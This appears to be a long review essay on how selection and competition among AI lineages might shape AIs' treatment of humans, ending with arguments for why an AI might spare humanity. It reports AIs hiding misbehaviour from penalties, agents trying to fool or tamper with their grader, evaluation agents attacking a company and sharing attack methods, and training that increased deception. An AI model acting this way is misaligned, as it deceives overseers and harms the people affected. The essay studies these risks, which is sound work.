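Lo and Zhao model this with two heritable types of human. Careful humans check before they restore an AI, which lowers their fitness, and careless humans restore AIs at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AIs, the careful ones have fewer descendants and gradually disappear. Selection on the AIs depends on the average accuracy of everyone who might restore them. In the example with no self-repair, that average has to exceed 0.855, so about 71% of humans would have to check, even if they never made a mistake. Below that level, selection favours AIs that don't help, and the humans who still check get no benefit from it.

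Checking can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit, perhaps because the AIs they restore serve them first. Even then, it spreads only if enough people already do it, and otherwise dies out, because more checking leads to more helpful AIs, which makes checking more worthwhile.

Biological selection would be much slower among people than among AIs, since Lo and Zhao count between 25 and 120 AI generations to one human generation. People can also change their behaviour much faster than their genes change. They could pay inspectors out of taxes, as they do for restaurants and aircraft, so nobody would have to volunteer. Countries could still free-ride, because a country that spent nothing on inspection would benefit from the help that other countries' inspectors had encouraged AIs to give.

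### Help that falls short of what people need

Even if selection favours some help, humans may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow slowly without AI, that helpful AIs add to this growth, and that the rest reduce it. The effect gets stronger as AIs come to outnumber people. If it can grow without limit, humans need the share of helpful behaviour to exceed

harm / (benefit + harm),

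where benefit is what a helpful action adds to human growth and harm is what a self-directed one takes away. If the two are equal, at least half of what AIs do has to be helpful. A share of 20% is enough only if a helpful action does more than four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm.

If AIs can't recover from failures alone, they endanger themselves by harming people. As humans become fewer, they restore fewer AIs, so each failure shrinks the AI population more. The AIs collapse and humans recover, at least until AIs multiply again. Under these assumptions, the human population can't dwindle to nothing. This part of Butler's conjecture holds up best, although people survive through repeated disasters and AIs show them little kindness.

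If AIs can multiply fast enough without human repair, nothing stops the decline. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could do more repair, so selection favoured more help as humans multiplied. Two runs began identically and differed only in when failures struck. In the first, the AIs suffered five failures within one human generation, which slowed their growth. This gave humans time to multiply until selection favoured enough help, and both populations kept growing. In the second, the AIs suffered only one failure in that time, so they multiplied before enough of them were helpful, and the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 such runs, the AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations.

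### While humans control the copying

For now, people decide which AIs to run and copy, which gives them a more direct method than repair. They could make fewer copies of any AI they judged selfish. If their judgement were perfect, this would favour helpful AIs whenever being selfish reduced an AI's copies by more than helping did.

When inspectors make mistakes, a heavy penalty can favour AIs that only pretend to help. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping leaves an AI with 10% fewer copies and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. An AI can also pretend to help, which leaves it with 15% fewer copies, or copy itself where inspectors can't reach it, which leaves it with 20% fewer. If the penalty removes 30% of an offender's copies, honest helpers do best. If it removes 90%, pretenders do best, because inspectors punish some honest helpers by mistake and never catch the pretenders. In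 this example, honest helpers do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

AIs have already behaved in ways that resemble pretence. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Neither case shows selection between lineages, but both suggest that present AIs are capable of pretence.

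If people lost control of copying, even honest helpers might not last. Suppose humans then restored AIs at random, helping reduced an AI's rate of copying by 5% per AI generation, and fifty AI generations passed in each human generation. The ratio of AIs that always helped to AIs that never did would fall by a factor of about 13 in one human generation.

With better targeting, the decline could be slow enough to mislead people. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations of mostly helpful AIs after human control had ended. Over the first human generation, helpful behaviour averaged at least 87% in each population, even though selection was pushing it towards 48%, 38% and 20%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People who saw AIs behave well for a lifetime would therefore learn little about how the AIs' distant successors would treat humans.

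To keep control, people also have to be able to manage without AI for a while. Lo and Zhao apply the insurance formula to this too. The favoured share of people who keep up independent skills is the chance that AI systems fail in a human generation, divided by the disadvantage of keeping up those skills. If the chance is 3% and the disadvantage is 30%, the share is 10%. As AI became more reliable, the share would shrink and humans would have less power to refuse an AI they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss of control, though in Lo and Zhao's model it happens because the machines work well.

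### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that AIs in the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one program might easily all do the same thing, in which case the lineage can't spread its risks and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example with perfect targeting, never helping then wins once self-repair reaches about 0.6% of human repair. When the AIs act independently, help doesn't disappear until self-repair reaches about 20%.

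Nobody has good figures for most of the other quantities either, least of all for how often a whole lineage would fail at once. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values, with failures in between 0.1% and 5% of generations and costs between 2% and 50%. Even assuming no self-repair, the most favourable case for humans, selection favoured enough help for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. The figure was 99.7% when failures were more frequent, targeting more accurate, help less costly and the human requirement lower, but none of these changes alone raised it above about 20%. Payments worth 20% raised it to 36%. These percentages depend on which values Lo and Zhao chose to try, so they aren't estimates of humanity's chances.

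The model also has no firms, governments or wages, and it reduces human interests to the size of the population, which doesn't show how well people live. It leaves out strategy as well, so an AI in the model can't foresee that humans will stop being useful and prepare for it.

### Rival AIs with a human customer

People are in a stronger position when several AIs compete to influence their decisions. Collina and colleagues consider a person who takes advice from AIs whose goals all differ somewhat from hers. They prove that, under certain conditions, she can do almost as well as she would with a perfectly loyal adviser.

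The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the human's goals, even if no single AI shares them. Mathematically, the human's goals lie approximately within the "convex hull" of the AIs' goals, the set of all such averages. One example is a doctor who consults AIs built by drug companies. Each AI wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its maker's drugs. Each bias favours a different company, so the biases cancel out if all the companies take part.

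Suppose companies A and B each make a drug, and each has an AI that advises a doctor. Her patient would gain 6 from drug A and 10 from drug B. Each AI values the patient's gain, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug and minus 3 if she prescribes the other. Company A's AI gets 9 if she prescribes A and 7 if she prescribes B, so it would hide the truth if it were her only adviser. Company B's AI gets 3 if she prescribes A and 13 if she prescribes B, so it will tell her that B is better. If A were the better drug, company A's AI would tell her.

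The proof generalises this. If the doctor is doing worse than she could, better advice would raise her payoff and therefore the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs. At least one AI would then gain by giving that advice, so the situation can't be stable. If the average differs from her goals by at most *ε*, she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a loyal adviser. This holds if a loyal adviser could show her the best choice, or if she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best.

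Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist by asking a language model to rate films, using 100 differently worded prompts. Measured against people's ratings, the best weighted average of the answers had an error about 71% smaller than the best single answer. A simple average did worse than the best single answer, so the weights matter. In a similar test on moral judgements, the best weighted average cut the error by about half, but the comparison was with a language model's answers to another prompt, not a human's. In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition itself. Competition reliably helped the user when the averaging condition held, but not always when it didn't.

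The theorem assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what the AIs tell her, and that the AIs can't change how they respond once she has started using them. In an AI society, the averaging condition would be harder to meet. If every lineage wanted land for data centres, every weighted average of their goals would favour taking it too, and adding more lineages wouldn't help the people living there. The theorem also assumes that the AIs affect the world only through the user's decisions. A drug company's AI that could treat patients without the doctor would have no reason to tell the doctor anything.

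## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

An AI that needs nothing from humans may still need other AIs, which could refuse to deal with it unless it treated humans well. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests whether such refusals could keep a population of AIs generous to humans. In its simulation, language models manage 100 farms. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each manager then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in winning more farms. Humans give nothing in return, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model they repair the AIs that help them.

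Every manager follows a "constitution", a short list of written principles, and sees its partner's constitution before agreeing to trade. In each round 40 farms close and new ones replace them. A manager that invests more beer is more likely to win a new farm, which inherits that manager's constitution. Every manager revises its constitution each round to record what it has learned, such as which seeds grow best. On about a quarter of the farms, the model first rewrites one principle from scratch, given only information about what happened there in the last round.

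### Altruists and enforcers

An altruist's constitution requires it to send at least half its beer to humans. An enforcer must do the same and also refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't promise humans at least 40%. Enforcement tends to break down because an enforcer that stops checking its partners still shares with humans, so other enforcers still trade with it and it loses nothing. Farms that share without checking can therefore spread, and selfish farms can then trade with them.

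A norm enforcer also refuses any partner that isn't selective about its own partners in the same way. If it drops this rule, the other norm enforcers immediately stop trading with it. Chassang also designed a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which relaxes its rules when few others share. He ran each starting constitution ten times, for 100 rounds each time, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Starting constitution | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Humans' share |
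|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. They also do badly once selfish farms become common. Suppose selfish farms make up a fraction *u* of the population and norm enforcers make up the rest. Each kind trades only with its own kind, so a selfish farm makes *u* units of beer on average and invests all of it. A norm enforcer makes 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms grow faster when

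*u* > (1 − *u*) / 2,

which means they need only a third of the population to start winning. Norm enforcers need two thirds. If random changes keep turning one kind into the other, the population will tip towards selfishness far more often than it tips back. By Chassang's formula, when such changes are very rare, a population of ten would consist of norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

In the theoretical version, pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this problem by acting exactly like selfish farms while they are in a minority. They start sharing only when there are enough of them to win, so humans get nothing from them until then. This resembles the waiting strategy behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Chassang gave the language models a milder version, which sends humans 30% even when its trading partner promises humans nothing. This version delivered about a quarter more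 beer than the other enforcers, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its managers also had an advantage, because only they learned what share of the beer humans had received in the last round.

None of the constitutions stopped the decline. Over the last twenty rounds, humans received only about 6% of the beer in the runs that began with altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers. Random rewriting of the constitutions, rather than competition, may be the main reason. A constitution has room for ten principles, so the model rewrites any given principle on about 2.5% of farms per round. Even without competition, only about 10% of farms would still have their original sharing rule after 90 rounds. If those farms gave half their beer and the rest gave none, humans would receive about 5%. Rewriting might sometimes produce a new sharing rule, in which case that figure would be higher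 and competition would account for more of the decline. But Chassang had no control condition in which farms closed and spread at random, so it's hard to tell how much competition contributed. His comparison between constitutions is more reliable, because they all went through the same random rewriting.

The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The order was also the same in a single run with gpt-5-mini, but ordinary enforcers moved slightly ahead of norm enforcers when Chassang changed how the model picked principles to rewrite.

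AIs can enforce sharing only if they can tell who shares. Managers in this game read a partner's principles but not its accounts, so a farm that promised half its beer and sent none could still find partners. Chassang suggests that agents might judge one another by past choices instead. He also points out that refusing to trade cannot enforce sharing once production is concentrated in a few hands.

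### A loss that nobody selected for

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control with random replacement in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic questions about five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before any question. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

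In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of one) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, which had no money, they replaced two random agents each round with altered copies of random agents. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

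| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though agents neither gained nor lost anything by being wrong. Agents that wrote out their working tended to get more answers right but went bankrupt sooner. The prompts that spread included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

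The agents could not have planned this, because they never learned the payment rule, had no memory and got no feedback. Accuracy also rose somewhat under random replacement, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. That rise was not statistically significant, but it shows why a control is necessary. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy under fines and both declines under token charges to selection. They can't attribute the longer answers under fines to selection, because those answers were not clearly longer than the ones in the control.

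Competition could eliminate a value in the same way, even if the value itself used no resources. If AIs that reason at length are also more likely to notice that they are about to hurt someone, a market that charges for reasoning would make them both quicker and more dangerous. Competition could also preserve a value that depended on a profitable ability. Arithmetic can't show which values are linked to abilities in this way, but Pilgrim and colleagues cite a worrying case in which training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated ways.

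The market was very simple. Its agents never traded or talked, and its customers kept paying for wrong answers. Real customers would stop if they checked the answers, but often they can't or don't.

### Generosity between strangers

Vallinder and Hughes had earlier studied whether agents would learn to be generous to one another, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for twelve rounds. In each pair, one agent is the donor, and the other receives twice what the donor gives. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. But the donor can see how much the recipient gave its own last partner, and how that partner had behaved before, going back at most three rounds.

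After the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more over the generations, those running GPT-4o gave less, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change.

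Even the Claude agents became cooperative in only three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small initial difference may determine whether a society becomes generous, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

In another version, donors could spend some of their own resources to take resources away from a recipient. The option to punish helped only some of these agents, although Millidge expects competition to reward anger at cheats. The Claude agents grew richer and hardly ever punished, while the Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and grew poorer.

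The experiment had no control in which agents survived at random, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Some of the increase in generosity may therefore have come from the way Claude writes strategies. Selection probably contributed too, since generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises a different objection, that the earlier game has a fixed end and so gives selfish agents no stable reason to cooperate. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the agents didn't know when the game would end. The paper instead studies repeated giving among selfish agents that can gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the results as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read one another's messages before they act.

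Agents that cooperate with one another may still harm people. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of AIs that represent rival firms and learn to keep prices high together.

### Whether machines prefer machine writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested a choice that none of these agents had to make, between a human and another AI. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between items, one described by a human and the other by an AI, and saw each pair in both orders. Research assistants were given similar choices without knowing which texts were written by AI.

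When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, while people chose it for 36%. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). There was no gap for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of text.

Yu (2025) argues in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may be responding to a certain style rather than to AI authorship as such. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that style could be the cause, but argue that the harm to people is the same. An AI buyer that mistakes polished AI prose for a better product will still pass over the human seller.

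All five models seem to share this taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model had a special preference for its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be due to chance. The data make a preference of more than about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a business interest in the question, but anyone can check his figures against the public data.

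A taste for AI prose that all lineages share is worse for humans than separate tastes would be. If each lineage liked only its own prose, a human seller would be no worse off than an AI seller from another lineage, but a shared taste puts the human at a disadvantage with every lineage. People could pay an AI to write their advertisements, an expense that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax", but only while they could afford it.

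Labels can make AI models favour writing attributed to humans. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and 13 AI models judged literary passages. Labelling an AI passage as human work made people choose it 14 percentage points more often and the AI models 34 points more often. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that AI judges favoured human names over the names of language models.

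A machine customer might not need a label, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether its author is human or AI. It's unclear whether a model that recognised a human author would favour the person or still prefer the AI's style. The five models that Laurito and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and their preferences were not very firm. In a typical run that Żatuchin could check, the order of the two texts decided about 40% of the choices.

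### Networks outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and says that no humans take part. The second claim is doubtful, because a report by the security company Wiz, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control". People may therefore have produced some of what looks like AI behaviour.

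Attention on Moltbook is very unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. Conversations also seem shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents may be producing a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange, although their social life might instead take a form unlike ours. These findings concern who talks to whom, and an agent that attracts more replies isn't necessarily copied more often.

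Ideas can spread between agents even when the agents don't multiply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Chassang quotes from the investigators' reports. The agents set up a message board where they exchanged passwords and methods of attack. An early agent passed on a mistaken belief about how the evaluators scored the task, and later agents accepted it. One agent noted that the attack was outside its assignment but carried on because its peers were doing it, while another called it "clearly unethical" and refused.

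The reports contain no evidence that any agent made a full copy of itself. Chassang compares the spread of ideas to the way bacteria pass genes to their neighbours, sometimes across species. If values can spread this way, an AI society's values could change without any lineage growing or shrinking.

### Habits learned from people

All these models were trained on human writing before they interacted, so it's difficult to separate the effects of competition from what they learned from people. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents received no instructions about how to behave. When they competed for mates instead of for survival, they stopped attacking one another completely. The paper calls the models' training data a kind of "genetic memory". The agents may have been peaceful because their training data included writing about courtship, and AIs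 trained without it might behave differently.

The same doubt applies to a case in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025). An agent instructed to pursue its own survival and reproduction identified another agent of its own type as its most dangerous rival and attacked it. A coalition of moral agents later eliminated the attacker. This fits Millidge's view that groups of cooperators beat loners, but it is one case, and human stories often end the same way.

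Chassang, Pilgrim and colleagues, and Vallinder and Hughes all applied selection to written instructions and left the underlying model unchanged, so every generation of agents started with the same habits from training. AIs that trained their own successors could lose those habits. El and Zou's 2025 paper, which Language Log discusses, comes closer to this because it changed the models themselves, training them to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to be truthful.

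Short experiments can also miss slow changes. In the earlier example, the lineage that grows by 9% a cycle eventually loses its lead to the rival that grows by 10%. But after 100 cycles, the length of Chassang's runs, the slower lineage would still have about 97.5% of the resources. An experimenter who stopped there could easily conclude that its values would last.

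## Reasons an AI might have to keep humans for its own ends

Even if competition left AIs with no concern for people, they might still find people useful. Several writers have made this case in texts addressed to future AIs. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives about forty reasons not to exterminate humanity, which Turchin hopes an AI will read before it is powerful enough to try. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter that makes a similar case, and *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates it. Miller and colleagues mostly assume that the AI neither loves nor hates us, and would spare us only if that helped it get something else.

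Being useful to an AI may not keep humans safe. It matters whether something else would serve the AI as well, whether the people would have to be alive and free, and how many of them the AI would need. For example, miners took canaries underground to warn them of gas until electronic detectors did the job better. Tanners need only the hides of dead cattle. A zoo that wants to save a species of frog needs only a few hundred frogs.

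### Trade and the value of land

People who expect AIs to trade with us often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

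| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both still get what they want, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is bigger in buns, so it gains by leaving some of the hot dogs to Sylvania.

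An AI in Freedonia's position would gain by buying something from people, but this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing and leaves out the land and energy they use. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many went to glue factories. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but that the land was sometimes worth more to them than the trade.

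Consider a woman who translates for an AI. Her work is worth 10 units a day to the AI, which pays her 6, so the AI gains 4. If it covered her house and garden with solar panels and computers, it would gain 100. Trade protects her only if

*S* > *L* − *K*,

where *S* is what the AI gains by trading with her, *L* is what it would gain from her land and energy, and *K* is the cost of taking them, including any fight, fine or loss of reputation. Here, *K* would have to be more than 96 a day. Nearly every argument for keeping humans tries to raise either *S* or *K*.

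Even an AI that respected a person's property might not pay her enough to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If an AI could do her day's work with half a kilowatt-hour, and computers were plentiful, nobody would pay her more than that half kilowatt-hour was worth. That wouldn't buy the energy in her food, let alone the land to grow it on.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that AIs' time might become so valuable that AIs would pay people to do the less profitable jobs, even if AIs could do every job better. This could happen if computers were scarce, because an AI that spent an hour translating would give up an hour of more profitable work. But if computers were scarce because there was too little power or too few sites for data centres, people's land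 would be more valuable too.

An AI does some jobs better without human help. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis also often do worse than the AI alone. Comparative advantage applies only when people can do a separate part of the work without getting in the way.

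Turchin suggests that an AI might keep people to sort rubbish, since human bodies repair and reproduce themselves and do complicated computing with little energy. He concedes that tiny machines could do the work more efficiently. The AI would have to keep these people alive, but it wouldn't have to keep them free, and it would need only enough of them to sort the rubbish.

### The price of leaving us alone

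An AI with the whole Solar System to use might not bother with our land, since the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that $77 is the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Sparing us is easier if the AI gives up very little by doing so, but it still needs a reason. It might spare us if it cared about people even slightly, but that is a different argument from saying we would be useful to it.

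Turchin's answer is that when the price is tiny, a tiny use will do. He allows ten tons of material per person for a home in space, which comes to about 100 billion tons for everyone. That is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner Solar System. But his estimates also show how much an AI could save by keeping less than the whole of humanity:

| What the AI keeps | Material it needs, by Turchin's estimates |
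|---|---|
| Information about humans | Several milligrams |
| A small group of people | Several thousand tons or less |
| Everyone, in space habitats | About 100 billion tons |
| The Earth | 6,000 billion billion tons |

A use for humans would have to justify each step down this table separately. An AI that wanted human DNA or history could stop at the first row, and one that wanted a living specimen could stop at the second.

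Timing is also a problem, because while an AI society was still confined to Earth, our land would make up a large part of what it could reach. Turchin accepts that our atoms would be worth more to a young AI than to one that had spread into space, though he thinks a young AI would also have more to fear from a fight.

Turchin asks AIs to use a millionth of their resources to be kind to us. Competition wouldn't quickly remove a lineage that did this. If it gave up that much each cycle, it would take about 690,000 cycles to fall to half the size of a rival that gave up nothing. The more immediate danger is that the rival takes the land people live on. Even if ninety-nine lineages decided that the Earth was worth more with people on it, the hundredth could still build on it unless the others were willing to stop it.

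### Humans as data

Language models learned much of what they know from human writing, and Miller and colleagues offer AIs more training data in exchange for human survival. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* gives a general reason why an AI might accept. Whatever an agent wants, it does better if it understands the world, and it improves its understanding by finding new patterns. Its own simulations can only work out the consequences of what it already knows. To learn something new, it has to study something complicated that it didn't make, and life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the most complicated thing anyone has found. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips, but expected to meet a rival from another star, might study us in case something it learned helped it win. It might also leave us alone, because interfering would spoil the data.

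One reader asked how likely it was that, of all the ways to arrange the same molecules, a society of happy people would be the best source of surprises. An AI might learn more from people forced to be creative, from a species bred to be complicated and obedient, or from a carefully built chaotic machine. The reply was that interfering with people contaminates the data, much as training a language model on too much text from other models makes it worse. That gives an AI some reason not to enslave people, but it might still prefer the machine.

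*AI Needs Us?* argues that no model of humanity could replace the original. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million sevens, but one that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to be nearly as long as the results themselves. If a human life is more like the coin tosses, an AI can't store it in a shorter form and can find out exactly what people will do only by watching them.

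That may be true, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to know. The motions of the molecules in a jar of gas are also too complicated to summarise exactly, and nobody keeps the jar for that reason. One commenter observes that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to calculate them, so an AI that wanted to maximise its knowledge might turn our atoms into computers for calculating pi. The author replies that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects. Pi is indeed simple in that sense, since a short program generates all its digits. But another commenter thinks an AI could create much more interesting things than humans, because it would design them to be interesting, whereas humans, like rocks, just happened to be there.

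An AI might have a special interest in its own origins. Turchin suggests that it would simulate human history to work out how often civilisations like ours produce AIs, and therefore what kinds of alien AI it might meet. It would need facts about real people to make the simulations accurate. Once it had enough of these facts, it could keep scans and archives and do without the people.

A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* makes this point and adds a stranger possibility, in which the AI experiments on real people instead of simulated ones. It would put them on thousands of planets under artificial skies, like the hero of *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know his town is a television set. This AI would need enormous numbers of living humans, but would never tell them the truth or let them leave.

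*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that humans might notice an AI's blind spots. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could get more varied advice by designing many kinds of mind, which would also use less energy than people do. In an AI society, rival lineages could supply some of this variety. But lineages trained on the same data might share blind spots, just as the five language models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment all preferred AI-written prose. Human advisers would be useful for as long as the AIs shared blind spots, but advising them would take only a small number of people.

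### Humans as a backup

In Lo and Zhao's model, humans are useful because they restore AIs after a failure. People might also be a backup for machines in general. If a war or a solar storm destroyed every computer on Earth, human survivors could eventually build new ones, as their ancestors did.

Keeping humans so that they could rebuild AI after a disaster would take many more people than a gene bank or a museum, and they would need a good deal of freedom. A few thousand captives couldn't run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make chips. But a population with that ability could also build a rival AI before any disaster happened. The rebuilt machines might also have different goals from the old ones, and an AI that only wants to make paperclips gains nothing from successors that make something else. It would probably do better to bury spare copies of itself on the Moon.

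Miller and colleagues also argue that an AI should keep humans in case it discovers a use for them later. It will learn a great deal, and bringing us back might take more resources than keeping us. Suppose keeping us takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and a use for us would be worth a thousandth of them. Keeping us is then worthwhile if the chance of finding such a use is more than one in a million.

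The chance would shrink as the AI learned more and still found no use for us. One commenter, replying to the letter as an AI with no interest in humans, expects to keep us "in some form" for a while but warns that its uncertainty won't save us for long. The AI could also keep most of its options without keeping anyone alive. Turchin himself recommends that an AI that must kill humanity freeze or scan our brains so it could restore us if it changed its mind.

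Turchin argues that an AI should wait before killing us because it could still do so later, but might not be able to undo it. But sparing us could also have an irreversible result, if people used the time to build a rival that destroyed the first AI.

### What others might think of an AI that killed its makers

If AIs trade with one another, they need to know that their property is safe. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI which took human property would make other AIs worry about their own, so it has a reason to leave ours alone. The commenter who plays the AI asks why machines with no interest in humans would think any worse of that AI. Europeans who took land from Native Americans kept trading land among themselves, using deeds and courts.

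Sparing humans is also weak evidence of good character if it takes few resources. Suppose a good reputation would increase an AI's income by 1%, and sparing humans would take a billionth of its income. Even an AI that planned to betray its partners would spare them, so the partners would learn nothing from it. They might learn more by inspecting the AI's code. Some AIs would refuse, to avoid showing strangers their weaknesses, and might offer their treatment of humans as evidence instead. But partners in another star system would find it hard to tell real recordings of thriving people from fake ones.

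Miller and colleagues extend the argument to aliens. An AI that spread through the galaxy might meet living creatures who distrusted a machine that had killed its makers. Those creatures might be our distant relatives, if life spread from one planet to several others. Turchin considers whether aliens are already watching us, though he puts the probability that UFOs are connected to them below 1%. An AI that took any of this seriously would still have to guess what the aliens valued. Creatures who had survived their own AIs might punish it for killing humans, but an alien AI that had killed its makers would have no obvious reason to object.

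How much an AI cared about such distant strangers would depend partly on how it made decisions. An AI that considered just the effects of its actions would spare us only if someone might find out and respond. Some decision theories tell an agent to choose as if it were choosing for every agent that reasons in the same way. An AI that followed one of these might spare its makers in order to live in a universe where AIs generally did so, but only if it expected some benefit from that rule.

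Most AIs would create other agents, so they would benefit from a rule against destroying one's creators. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that spares humans helps establish this rule, and so has less to fear from the agents it creates. Suppose each generation spends 1% of its resources on caring for its makers and later receives care worth 5%. If successors care only for those who cared for their own makers, every generation gains by keeping the rule.

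This argument applies particularly well to an AI society, where one generation would follow another indefinitely. But the rule of caring for one's predecessors doesn't have to start with humans. AIs could teach their successors to look after older AIs, and this would work just as well if the first generation of AIs had killed all humans.

### Whether the world might be a test

Turchin describes a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson. Nelson promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile AIs, see what they did to simulated humans, and switch off any that destroyed the humans. A hostile AI that had read the promise couldn't rule out that it was in one of the simulations.

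Let *s* be the probability that the AI is in such a test, and *e* the fraction of its resources that it would take to spare humans. If it spares them, it keeps 1 − *e* of its resources. If it kills them, it keeps everything with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise loses everything, so it keeps 1 − *s* on average. It therefore does better to spare them whenever

*s* > *e*.

If *e* is the millionth that Turchin asks for, even a two-in-a-million chance that the AI is being tested is enough reason to keep humans. The AI would also have to treat people well, since a simulator who cared about humans would check on more than their survival. The possibility of a test could therefore protect large numbers of living, free people, which few other uses for humans would do. But the argument depends on the simulators already caring about us, even though the AI only has to fear them.

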